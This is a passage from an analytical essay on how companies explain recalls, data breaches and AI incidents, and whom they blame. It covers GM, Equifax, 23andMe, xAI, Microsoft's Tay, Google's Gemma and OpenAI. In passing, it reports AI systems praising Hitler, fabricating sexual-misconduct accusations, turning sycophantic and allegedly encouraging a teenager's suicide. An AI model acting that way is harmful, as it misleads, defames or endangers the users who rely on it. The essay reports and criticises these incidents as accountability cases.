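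Recalls and data breaches also differ in ways unrelated to the wording of the notices. A carmaker usually knows which cars contain a bad part because it built them, while a breached company may not know what a thief copied. The carmaker can offer a repair that removes the danger, but nobody can make stolen data secret again. Because NHTSA receives each draft recall letter in advance, any benefit of the letters might come from its scrutiny rather than from the required wording. The letters don't always work, and NHTSA can order a follow-up if too few owners respond.

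A better test would change the rules for one kind of letter and not the others. California came close in January 2016, when it began requiring a set title and headings in breach letters. A year later, it was still the only state with such a rule, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2017). But the headings spread beyond California. Of the 106 Maryland notices from 2018 that had headings, 100 followed California's wording and order.

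What companies wrote under those headings seems to have changed much less. Of the 2014 letters Bisogni studied, 61% gave the date the company discovered the breach and 60% gave the date of the breach itself. In the 2018 notices Zou and colleagues studied, the figures were 65% and 64%. The samples come from different sets of states, so small differences mean little, but the figures show no large improvement. In most of the 2018 notices, companies still hedged about whether the reader's data was involved.

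Zou and colleagues point out that companies included mandatory details more often than optional ones. Maryland required them to list the types of data exposed, and 94% did, while about 65% included the optional dates. This suggests that legal requirements affect what companies disclose, but 93% also explained the cause, which Maryland didn't require. Companies seem willing to volunteer a cause, perhaps because they can choose which one to name, while a date is harder to present favourably.

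### General Motors' words to avoid

A carmaker has to write the prescribed sentence only after it decides that a safety defect exists. Before that, its engineers describe the problem in their own words, and General Motors (GM) tried to influence those words too.

In 2008, GM held a training session for engineers who worked on vehicle interiors. The slides became public as an attachment to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the regulator's settlement with the company. One slide lists "judgment words" that engineers should keep out of reports and presentations. The Hill's *GM to staff* counted 69 words and phrases. Engineers could easily do without some of them, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also includes "bad", "problem", "serious", "failure", "dangerous", "defect" and "safety". Another slide, reproduced in the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint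 lead to complacency at GM?*, gives replacements. Engineers were to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

Part of this is good advice. The slides contrast comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" with a report that the windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. The report is much more useful to an engineer. But the slides also show that GM worried about outsiders reading its documents. GM told staff to imagine their words in a major newspaper and included, as a warning, a DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial.

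Replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design" also changes the meaning. A switch can match its drawings and still be dangerous because the drawings are wrong. An engineer who could only use the replacement phrase would have no way to report a bad design. GM discouraged both "defect" and "safety", but a carmaker's legal duty depends on those words, because it must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety.

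GM missed the legal deadline for reporting a defective ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from deploying. The recall eventually covered about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, GM admitted that it had broken the law by reporting the defect late and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations.

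The word list alone does not seem to explain GM's delay in reporting the defect. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014), NHTSA's acting head, criticised the slides for discouraging words that engineers need when they suspect a problem, but said only that such training "could have compounded" GM's other failings. Friedman also quoted an email from September 2012 in which a GM engineer explained that a driver's knee could turn off the ignition and that the airbags would then not deploy. The engineer described the problem clearly and without judgment words, as the slides recommended, but the people who received the email did not act on it, and GM did not report the defect until February 2014.

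The settlement required GM to disavow statements like those in the slides in its training, and that commitment continues after the order's three-year term ends. GM responded that it now encourages employees to discuss safety issues, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *GM to engineers*.

### Who decides on a "voluntary" recall

Companies often describe a recall as voluntary, which makes it sound like a favour. Under NHTSA's rules, the word can only mean that the manufacturer, rather than the head of NHTSA, decided that there was a defect. The letter to owners must state which of them decided. Once a carmaker decides that there is a defect, the law requires it to tell owners. GM's ignition recall was voluntary in this sense, but GM still paid $35 million because it had waited too long.

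A carmaker can challenge an NHTSA recall decision in court, but NHTSA can order it to write to owners in the meantime. In the letter, the carmaker must state that it is contesting the decision and summarise both the agency's evidence and its own.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a recall of a household product only after a formal hearing, so it usually negotiates the recall with the company, including the text of the announcement. In April 2021 it failed to reach an agreement with the exercise equipment maker Peloton and issued its own warning about the Tread+ treadmill, which could pull children and pets underneath it. The commission knew of 39 incidents, including the death of a child, and told families with small children or pets to stop using the machine.

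Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said there was no reason to stop using the treadmill as long as owners followed the safety instructions. In Benoit's terms, this was denial, with some of the blame shifted to customers. Less than three weeks later, Peloton and the commission jointly announced a recall of about 125,000 machines. Peloton's chief executive apologised and said the company had made a mistake in its first response.

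The recall was still officially voluntary, and the joint announcement didn't mention that Peloton had spent weeks resisting it. But the announcement did report 72 incidents, 29 injuries to children and one death, details that a vehicle recall letter doesn't have to include. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million to settle charges that included failing to report the danger promptly.

In the apology, Peloton's chief executive admitted to mishandling the commission's request for a recall, but not to having sold a treadmill that could trap a child, or to having known about the danger and not reported it.

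### When the repair is a download

Tesla objects to the word "recall". In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because its driver-assistance software, which it called Full Self-Driving Beta, could break traffic laws, for example by not stopping completely at a stop sign. Tesla fixed the fault by sending new software over the internet. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that using "recall" for such an update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong".

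Musk has a point about the ordinary meaning of "recall". Owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere, and readers of a headline about 363,000 recalled cars may think they did. If one purpose of a recall letter is to motivate owners to get a repair, the letter matters less when the repair arrives overnight.

Until the update arrives, drivers should know that the car may not stop properly at a stop sign, and afterwards they may want to know that it used to have this fault. NHTSA had already told Tesla in 2021 that a manufacturer must file a recall when it fixes a safety defect with an online update. Otherwise, a company could repair a dangerous fault without ever admitting it existed. A label such as "safety recall: software update, no visit needed" would meet Musk's objection and still disclose the defect.

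In its report to NHTSA, Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis but was recalling the cars "out of an abundance of caution". The same phrase appears in breach letters. One company in Zou and colleagues' sample used it to explain why it was notifying people without confirmation that the attacker had seen their forms. The phrase makes a company look conscientious for doing its duty. Tesla could use it in a report to the regulator, but section 577.8 would have barred the company from implying in a letter to owners that there was no defect.

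Driverless taxis create a different problem because there is almost nobody to send a recall letter to. Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States, announced its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other as it was being towed through Phoenix at an odd angle. The recall covered the software in 444 cars, which Waymo had finished updating a month before the announcement. Cruise, then its main rival, had recalled 950 cars in November 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

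The rules on recall letters are designed for manufacturers that sell cars to owners, who then drive them without knowing about the fault. A robotaxi company runs its own fleet, so the owner to notify is generally the company itself or a business partner. Passengers and pedestrians don't get a letter, but they can look up the recall report that the company files with NHTSA or read the company's own announcement, which has no prescribed wording.

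In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and it again described the recall as voluntary. The school district in Austin, Texas, which knew about the fault from cameras on its buses, had by then reported 19 such incidents to the company. It said five of them happened after Waymo claimed to have updated the software to fix the problem. The district was neither an owner nor a customer, so section 577.5 gave it no right to a letter.

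## Which cause gets named: an employee, a contractor, a user or the company's own decision

The theft at Larkfield depended on a thief, a forgetful engineer, a missing monitoring tool and a working internet connection, though nobody would call the connection its cause. Any incident has many necessary conditions like these, so a company that names one root cause is choosing among them.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that we blame a fire on a dropped cigarette and not on the oxygen in the room, because the oxygen is always there. We also tend to stop looking for causes once we reach somebody's deliberate act. Both habits favor a company after a security breach, because a break-in is deliberate and a forgotten password check is unusual, while a tight security budget is so ordinary that it hardly seems like a cause.

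### One chain, four places to stop

Larkfield's chain of events, with the manager's approval of the test included, looks like this:

Managers refuse the monitoring tool → a team manager approves a test with no plan for restoring the password check → an engineer turns the check off and forgets it → a thief copies 40,000 records

An investigator starts with the theft and works backwards, asking why each step was possible. Where the investigator stops determines who looks guilty and what Larkfield has to fix.

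| Larkfield's explanation | Who looks responsible | Repair that follows |
|---|---|---|
| "A criminal attacked us." | The thief | Call the police |
| "An employee forgot a step." | The engineer | Retrain or dismiss the engineer |
| "The test had no plan for restoring the check." | The team's manager | Have software turn the check back on automatically |
| "We had decided not to pay for monitoring." | The senior managers | Buy the tool and change how the company decides on security spending |

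If a contractor ran the server, Larkfield could blame the contractor instead. Benoit's point about Exxon and its captain would then apply, since Larkfield chose the contractor and agreed to the contract.

All four explanations are true, but some lead to better repairs than others. Accident investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent person in the same position could easily have made the same mistake. If so, dismissing the engineer will achieve little, because the next engineer could make it too.

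Tracing the cause further back does not always help. Larkfield would learn nothing useful from an account that went back to the investors who wanted higher profits, or to the invention of the database. A reasonable minimum is to trace the cause to a decision that someone at the company could have made differently and had reason to.

### One employee and one email

Equifax, an American credit bureau, announced in September 2017 that hackers had stolen personal data on 143 million people, a figure that later rose to 148 million. The hackers had used a known flaw in Apache Struts, the software behind a website where consumers could dispute their credit reports. The US government had warned Equifax in March that it needed to install a software patch.

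Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as chief executive of Equifax, explained the breach to Congress in October. In the *Prepared Testimony of Richard F Smith* (2017), he apologised, accepted that he was "ultimately responsible" and attributed the breach to "both human error and technology failures". He wrote that the vulnerable software "was not identified or patched", using a passive that leaves out who failed to do it.

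Under questioning, Smith said more specifically that one individual was responsible for passing on the instruction to patch and had not done so, according to the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives. The committee's chairman, Greg Walden, asked whether anybody double-checked such things. Smith replied that a scanner should have caught the flaw a few days later, but that outside lawyers were still investigating why it hadn't.

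Smith's spoken answer does better than his written one on the recoverability test, since the reader can at least tell whose omission he means. It is also less fair, because he blamed an employee before he had an explanation for the scanner.

The Republican staff of another House committee traced the breach to much earlier causes after spending 14 months on it and reviewing more than 122,000 pages of documents. In *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the committee called the breach "entirely preventable" and found that Equifax's IT management had no clear lines of authority. Equifax had also let more than 300 security certificates expire, including one that had been out of date for 19 months, which left the company unable to see the stolen data leaving its network. Fortune (2018) reported that the hackers had found a file of unencrypted user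 names and passwords inside the network, and that an audit had found serious deficiencies in how Equifax installed patches. The staff blamed "a culture of cyber security complacency", according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*.

The employee was Graeme Payne, a senior vice president. Equifax's security team had sent the warning to more than 400 people, and the committee's staff found that nobody had directed Payne to forward it. Equifax fired him the day before Smith testified. Payne told investigators it made no sense to expect someone at his level to forward every such alert to staff several layers below. He seems to be right on the substitution test, because another senior vice president would probably not have forwarded the email either.

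Smith spoke less than a month after the public learned of the breach, so he couldn't have known everything the committee later found. But he had run Equifax for 12 years and did not need an investigation to know how it was organised. Its head of security reported to its chief lawyer, while the staff who installed patches worked under the head of IT. He could have cited this division in October 2017 to explain why a warning could go astray.

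### An unauthorised change at xAI

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, blamed an employee without identifying one. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other subjects. xAI explained that there had been an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each question. The change had violated company policy and got around the review process.

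xAI called the change to the prompt "unauthorized," which separates the company from whoever made it, although xAI had presumably given that person access. The company's planned fixes suggest a different cause, its own inadequate checks. xAI promised new ones so that employees could not change the prompt without review, which means that at least one employee had been able to do so.

A similar incident had occurred in February, when users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. A careless or disobedient employee might explain one such incident, but after a second within three months, the better explanation is that xAI made its prompt too easy to change.

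In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. It also published the instructions it thought were responsible, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Readers could then judge whether the posts were surprising, but they still couldn't tell who had approved the update or whether anyone had tested it. Musk gave another explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which attributed more of the cause to users.

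### "Users negligently recycled"

Users are easy to blame because a company has many of them and some will always have done something unwise. 23andMe, which sells DNA tests, is a clear example. In 2023 an intruder tried to log in to 23andMe accounts with login details stolen from other websites. This method, called credential stuffing, works when people reuse passwords.

In a letter that December, quoted by SC Media, a lawyer for 23andMe told lawyers for customers suing the company that users had "negligently recycled and failed to update their passwords" after breaches unrelated to 23andMe.

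The attack on 23andMe worked only because some users had reused passwords, but more than 99% of the victims would have lost data however strong their own passwords were. Canadian and British regulators reported in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025) that the intruder got into 18,222 accounts and took information about almost 7 million people. Most of them lost data through a feature called DNA Relatives, which let each account see the profiles of up to 5,000 genetic matches.

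The regulators traced the breach to several decisions by 23andMe. The company required its employees to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, but made it optional for customers. About 78% of customers neither used it nor logged in through Google or Apple. 23andMe told the regulators that attackers had not broken into any of the accounts with these protections. The regulators concluded that requiring customers to use multi-factor authentication would very likely have prevented the breach.

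23andMe made its choice to avoid friction for its customers, who tended to be older and less comfortable with technology. That concern was reasonable, but the company could have offered codes by email or text message, which are easier to use than the authenticator app it offered, which only 0.2% of customers used. In August 2023, during the attack, 23andMe's chief product officer told colleagues that such codes were "drastically more secure than password alone". That discussion was about a new product, but it shows that the company understood the weakness of passwords alone before it blamed its users.

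23andMe also missed warnings that no customer could have acted on. In July the intruder logged in to one account more than a million times in a day and crashed the site. In August someone claimed to have stolen the data of 10 million customers, and the security team decided the claim was a hoax.

Unlike the lawyer's letter, ICO's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025) distinguished the cause of the harm from the duty to prevent it. The British regulator advised people to use a unique password for each account, but put the responsibility "first and foremost with companies". The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026) goes further. It alleges that the company tried to shift the blame to customers while it was negotiating and paying a ransom, partly in return for information about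 weaknesses in its own systems. If the state can prove this, 23andMe blamed its customers while knowing of causes within the company.

### Users who do what the product allows

23andMe would at least have preferred its users not to reuse passwords. Use and misuse are harder to tell apart with chatbots, because the companies that offer them invite people to type whatever they like.

Microsoft built Tay to learn from conversation, and people on Twitter taught it to be racist. In an apology reproduced by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability". It then admitted to a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack. The apology is better than 23andMe's letter because it includes the company's own error, though, as Fortune (2016) noted, Microsoft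 did not explain what the oversight was.

Microsoft wrote that the racist tweets from its chatbot Tay did not represent how it had designed Tay. Nobody at Microsoft wanted a racist chatbot, but the company had designed Tay to pick up language from strangers, and it did. Microsoft took responsibility for not foreseeing one kind of coordinated attack, but did not address its earlier decision to let the public train a chatbot in public. A few days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online, a mistake the attack did not cause.

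Google gave one technical explanation and two about users when Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in 2025 that Gemma, a small AI model, had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. In a letter described in Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash*, Google called such fabrications "technical issues common to large-language models". It added that problems arise when consumers use a model meant for developers, and when they enter "a misleading premise".

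Google had a good answer to Blackburn's complaint that Gemma was biased against conservatives. It wrote that anyone could put in a different name and see the same kind of error. That is evidence against political bias, but it also implies that Gemma might defame anybody. Google's point about a misleading premise is weaker. By Blackburn's account, the prompt asked whether she had ever been accused of rape. That question contains no assertion, and the correct answer was no.

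The complaint about consumers also raises the question of how they got access to Gemma, which had been available through AI Studio, a Google website. After Blackburn complained, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers by other means, a decision it could have made earlier. Blackburn called the letter an attempt "to dodge accountability" and objected that it did not explain how Google would prevent a repetition.

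Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In a court filing that November, OpenAI said any harm was caused, at least in part, by his "misuse" and unauthorised or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. It added that its terms require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

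OpenAI's court filing should be read differently from a press release, because a defendant normally lists every defence it might need, and misuse is a recognised defence in product lawsuits. ChatGPT's repeated suggestions to seek help are also relevant evidence about its behaviour. But "unforeseeable" is hard to accept. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. And on the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is a cause that OpenAI controlled and that a term of service could not fix.

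All these companies could truthfully say that the harm depended on something users did. That settles who was responsible only if the users' conduct was unusual or the company could not have planned for it. People have long reused passwords, provoked chatbots and confided in whoever would listen, and each company could change its product for everyone at once.

### A company that named its own decision

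OpenAI had given a very different kind of account in May 2025. On 25 April it had updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, praising bad ideas and validating people's doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. After a short first explanation, it published a longer one on 2 May about what it had missed.

OpenAI said that before the release, the model did well on automated tests and users in a trial seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these good results against the testers' vague impression. It released the update, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

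OpenAI also gave a technical cause. It had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it thought this had weakened another part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. A company that wanted to avoid responsibility could have named users' ratings as the root cause, but OpenAI also named its own decision to release the model despite its testers' doubts.

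In line with its explanation, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when it could not measure them well and the other tests looked good. Blaming the ratings alone would have led to a narrower fix, such as giving them less weight.

In its post, OpenAI did not explain why it had no pre-release test for sycophancy even though it had told its models not to be sycophantic. Its task was also easier than in the Raine case six months later, because it had already withdrawn the update and was not facing a lawsuit over it. Still, the post shows that a company can name its own decision as the cause, and describe what it knew at the time, without naming an employee.

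### Why engineers leave out blame

Blameless reviews leave out employees' names as standard practice, which did not begin as a way to protect companies. Google traces it to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. Its best-known theorist is Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners. He contrasts an old view, that human error causes accidents, with a new one, that human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system.

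Dekker assumes that people do not come to work to do a bad job. What they did must have made sense to them at the time, given what they could see, what they were trying to achieve and how much time they had. An investigator who knows the outcome easily forgets this and notices only the warnings the person missed. Dekker also argues that investigators construct a root cause, rather than find one, by deciding where to stop looking.

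John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, brought these ideas to a wide audience of software engineers in a 2012 essay. He argued mainly that if a company punishes an engineer for an outage, other engineers learn to keep quiet about the details of their mistakes. Managers then know less about how the work is actually done, so they cannot correct the conditions that lead to errors, and more errors follow. At Etsy, engineers who had made a mistake could describe what they did, expected and assumed without fear of punishment.

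Google illustrates the practice with an outage of its own. Engineers were taking one rack of machines out of service when part of the automated process failed, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as having no filter. Within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide.

Google wrote a deliberately bad postmortem of this event, in which it blames one engineer alone and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". In the good version, Google examines how one command could do so much damage and proposes limiting how many machines a single operation can affect. Google reports that these fixes made a similar incident three years later much less harmful.

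This is decent evidence that the repairs worked, but a postmortem that named people might have suggested the same repairs. Google also claims that its investment in postmortems has led to fewer outages, but gives no figures. The case for blamelessness rests more on logic than on any measured comparison, and that logic is strong where engineers have information that nobody else has.

Postmortems vary a lot in practice. A study described in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, collected templates from across the industry and then followed 12 engineers at one company for three months. The most common kind of template was mainly for record-keeping, often to show that the organisation "did something", whether or not it worked. Some templates included a reminder that root causes do not exist. The software developers still used the term "root cause", about four times as often as the operations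 engineers did.

### Blamelessness outside the company

Critics object that when a company publishes a blameless account, it leaves out its own responsibility as well as the engineer's. Suppose Larkfield tells its patients that "a gap in our testing process left a server open" and that its review was blameless. This account protects both the engineer and the managers who refused the tool from blame.

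Part of the objection is about who reads the postmortem. If it doesn't include names, Larkfield's staff can still ask who runs the testing process, but patients cannot. Omitting names is only a courtesy inside the company, but it leaves a gap in the public record.

Blamelessness protects engineers from managers who could end their careers. Google writes that a blameless postmortem assumes everyone "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". That is a sensible rule among colleagues. In a public account, however, the company is the powerful party and the readers are the people it has harmed. If it applies the rule to itself there, it clears its own management before anyone else has looked at the evidence.

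Google's advice shows how this could happen. In an imagined conversation, a vice president insists that someone must have known an idea was bad and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer gently rephrases this as a question about whether there were warning signs and why "we might have dismissed them". Inside Larkfield, asking that question could lead to the refused request for a tool, perhaps more quickly than looking for someone to blame would. But Larkfield could still leave the answer out of the public version.

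Defenders of blameless review reply, with good reason, that it was never meant to excuse the organisation. Dekker's new view moves attention from the person at the keyboard to budgets, schedules and tools, all of which managers control, so a review done properly should make a company look worse. Allspaw likewise said that engineers were still accountable, since they had to explain what happened and help make the system safer. Google's example of a good postmortem gives every repair an owner, because the company thinks official ownership leads to accountability. Google also recommends sharing postmortems widely, perhaps even with customers.

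The public record partly supports the defenders. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted a live database, and customers lost about six hours of data. In its public postmortem, GitLab referred to the engineer only as a numbered team member. It also disclosed that its backups had not been working, and that nobody had tested them regularly because the company had not made anyone responsible for doing so. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update likewise names no individuals and describes a clear mistake by the company.

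The Equifax and xAI cases are not evidence against blameless review, because neither company practised it in public. Smith singled out an individual at Equifax, and xAI accused an unnamed employee of breaking the rules, which is roughly the opposite of what Dekker recommends. So the critics are wrong about what blameless review requires, but they are right that a company can appeal to it and still choose which conditions to disclose. In 2026, for example, Anthropic appealed to blameless practice in a case where a contractor also received blame.

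The defenders' idea of accountability is also narrower than Bovens's. For Allspaw, engineers are accountable if they give an honest account and help with the repairs. Bovens would also require that someone else be able to ask questions and impose consequences. Inside a company, managers and senior reviewers can at least ask questions. When GitLab publishes a postmortem, its customers depend on the company's willingness to answer theirs.

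Much of the thinking behind blameless reviews began in aviation, where outside bodies investigate crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this and publishes its findings, including failures by airlines and manufacturers. It does not decide legal liability. Courts and regulators decide compensation and penalties separately, and federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots can speak fairly openly to safety investigators partly because holding the airline to account is someone else's job. Software companies have adopted blameless reviews but have no comparable standing body to investigate them.

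## When the machine is presented as the one at fault

A company that blames an employee, a contractor or a customer risks a public argument with that person. Blaming its software avoids that argument, because software can't contest the company's account in court or in the press. The explanation is also often partly true, since an AI system can produce an output that nobody at the company chose.

### Four barriers to accountability

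In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over tasks from people, more harm would occur without anyone answering for it. She was also one of the team when Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, updated the essay for machine learning. It describes four barriers to accountability:

- Many hands: this is the problem Bovens saw in large organisations, and it gets worse when several firms build parts of one system.
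- Bugs: people treat software errors as inevitable, so they hold nobody responsible for any particular one.
- The computer as scapegoat: once people have blamed the computer, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played.
- Ownership without liability: software companies claim strong property rights in their products, while their licences and terms of service deny responsibility for what the products do.

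Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible. In an ordinary program, an error usually means somebody wrote the wrong instruction. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from statistical patterns in data, and even a good one is sometimes wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If Larkfield sold such a system to its dental clinics, the system would misjudge about 600 of every 10,000 scans. Larkfield could tell a patient whose tumour was missed that the system was performing as promised. If the error rate later rose to 10%, Larkfield could call the extra errors a bug.

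Both replies leave out that somebody at Larkfield decided a 6% error rate was good enough and decided whether a dentist would check the scans. An error that once looked inevitable can also be considered negligence after better testing tools appear.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer for harm to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet caused the wound but intended nothing. But in interviews with 29 male computer science students, published in 1995, 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors, though the students presumably knew better than most people how a computer works.

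### When a person takes the blame for the machine

Sometimes a person is blamed instead of the automated system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this person can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The person blamed is usually whoever was nearest to the controls, even if they had little control over what happened.

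One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the other readings misled the operators into shutting off the backup pumps. Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The operators had made serious mistakes, but they had not designed the control room, and it was managers who had decided to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

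Rules can also direct blame towards an operator before anything has gone wrong. Under the American certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over in an emergency, even if the pilot then fails. But research on automation shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly, because their attention drifts and their skills fade while the machine does the work.

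In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Early headlines made the car the subject, as in "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona". The day after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Coverage turned to the safety driver after a released video showed her looking down. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the car drove itself. A reader told only that the car killed the woman, or that the driver looked away, would not learn of Uber's decision. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

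Sometimes the machine is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, which the *New York Times* attributed in a headline to a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way of seeing the malfunction and because the story became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. But Nissenbaum had warned about blaming the computer in this way. People at the manufacturer had decided to remove the hardware locks that prevented overdoses in earlier models and rely on software instead.

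Blaming the operator and blaming the computer both leave the people who designed the system out of the explanation. A company can even use the two in turn, advertising how much its product does without help and then, after a crash, pointing out that the driver was supposed to be watching. Cooper and colleagues accuse Tesla of something like this in accidents involving its Autopilot feature.

### Counting companies' responses

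Nissenbaum and Elish argue from a handful of cases, which can't show how often companies blame the machine. In an early attempt at a broader comparison, Prahl and Goh (2021) examined 23 AI failures, what the companies said about them and how the media reacted. Several strategies from existing theories of crisis communication seemed to work, while others tended to fail. They also saw signs of a new strategy, in which companies take advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for AI, but 23 cases are too few to measure how common it is.

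Later studies use much larger collections of incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. The database gathers news reports of harm involving AI, and since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from whoever built or used the system. They had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents. On closer reading, Richards and colleagues found that only five of these were official statements that the company had volunteered. (They give the total as 64 in one place, but 163 matches their percentages.)

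The other tagged reports mostly quoted people such as victims and legislators, or included comments made in response to questions from journalists or regulators. Those comments often shifted the blame. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a system for predicting sepsis, which made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, pointed out that customers could adjust it.

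One of the five official responses concerned a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a California shopping centre in 2016. The robot's maker, Knightscope, wrote that the machine had veered left to avoid the boy, and that he had then run backwards into it. His mother told reporters that the robot had hit him and kept moving. Knightscope made the robot the subject of the helpful action and the toddler the subject of the harmful one. A company can therefore describe its machine as acting without conceding that the machine did anything wrong.

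Richards and colleagues also conclude that knowing who was responsible does not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and used the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. I would not infer much from this about companies' willingness to explain themselves, because incidents with no known developer or user were over-represented among the tagged ones. No company had been identified in those incidents, so the responses came from victims, schools and lawmakers.

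In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) found many more statements. They used 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a separate public collection, and developed their categories by reading 200 cases in which something substantial had happened after the harm. A language model then applied the categories to the whole collection. It matched human coding 87% of the time on what had been done and 79% of the time on who had done it.

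| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the company or user responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation by anyone | 357 | 34% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation for those harmed | 65 | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of the product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The two studies counted different things, so their totals of 541 statements and five official responses don't conflict. Richards and colleagues counted only official statements that companies made on their own initiative. Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement by the party responsible, including apologies, excuses and flat denials. In one of their cases, Tesla answered a lawsuit over a crash by releasing vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault.

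Xiao and colleagues group penalties and compensation as "remedy", which appeared in 15% of incidents. Companies provided less of this remedy than the figure suggests, because regulators and other public bodies imposed 101 of the 114 penalties. AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It combines 9,705 entries from three collections of incidents, using one news article for each entry. A language model extracted the actions that followed each incident and sorted 6,893 entries into 32 types of response. Denial or avoidance appeared in only 3.3% to 4.4% of entries, depending on the collection.

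That figure is almost certainly too low. Popchanovska and colleagues meant the category for companies that explicitly reject responsibility or refuse to act, and for those that an article reports as stalling. Few articles are written about a company's silence. The model also saw only the category names, not their definitions. Another language model checked a sample of the extracted actions against the original articles and found 87% of them faithful. Most of the errors dropped a hedge or left out who was making the claim, which are the details that matter most in a study of how companies word their explanations.

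All three collections depend heavily on the press, so they overrepresent dramatic incidents and lawsuits and miss repairs that companies make quietly. We can also learn little from them about how often companies blame the machine, because none has a category for it. "The model made an error" could be an apology, an excuse or an incident report, depending on the rest of the sentence. Counting such explanations would require collecting the companies' full statements and coding the cause given in each, much as Bisogni and Zou did for breach letters.

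### Does blaming the AI protect the company?

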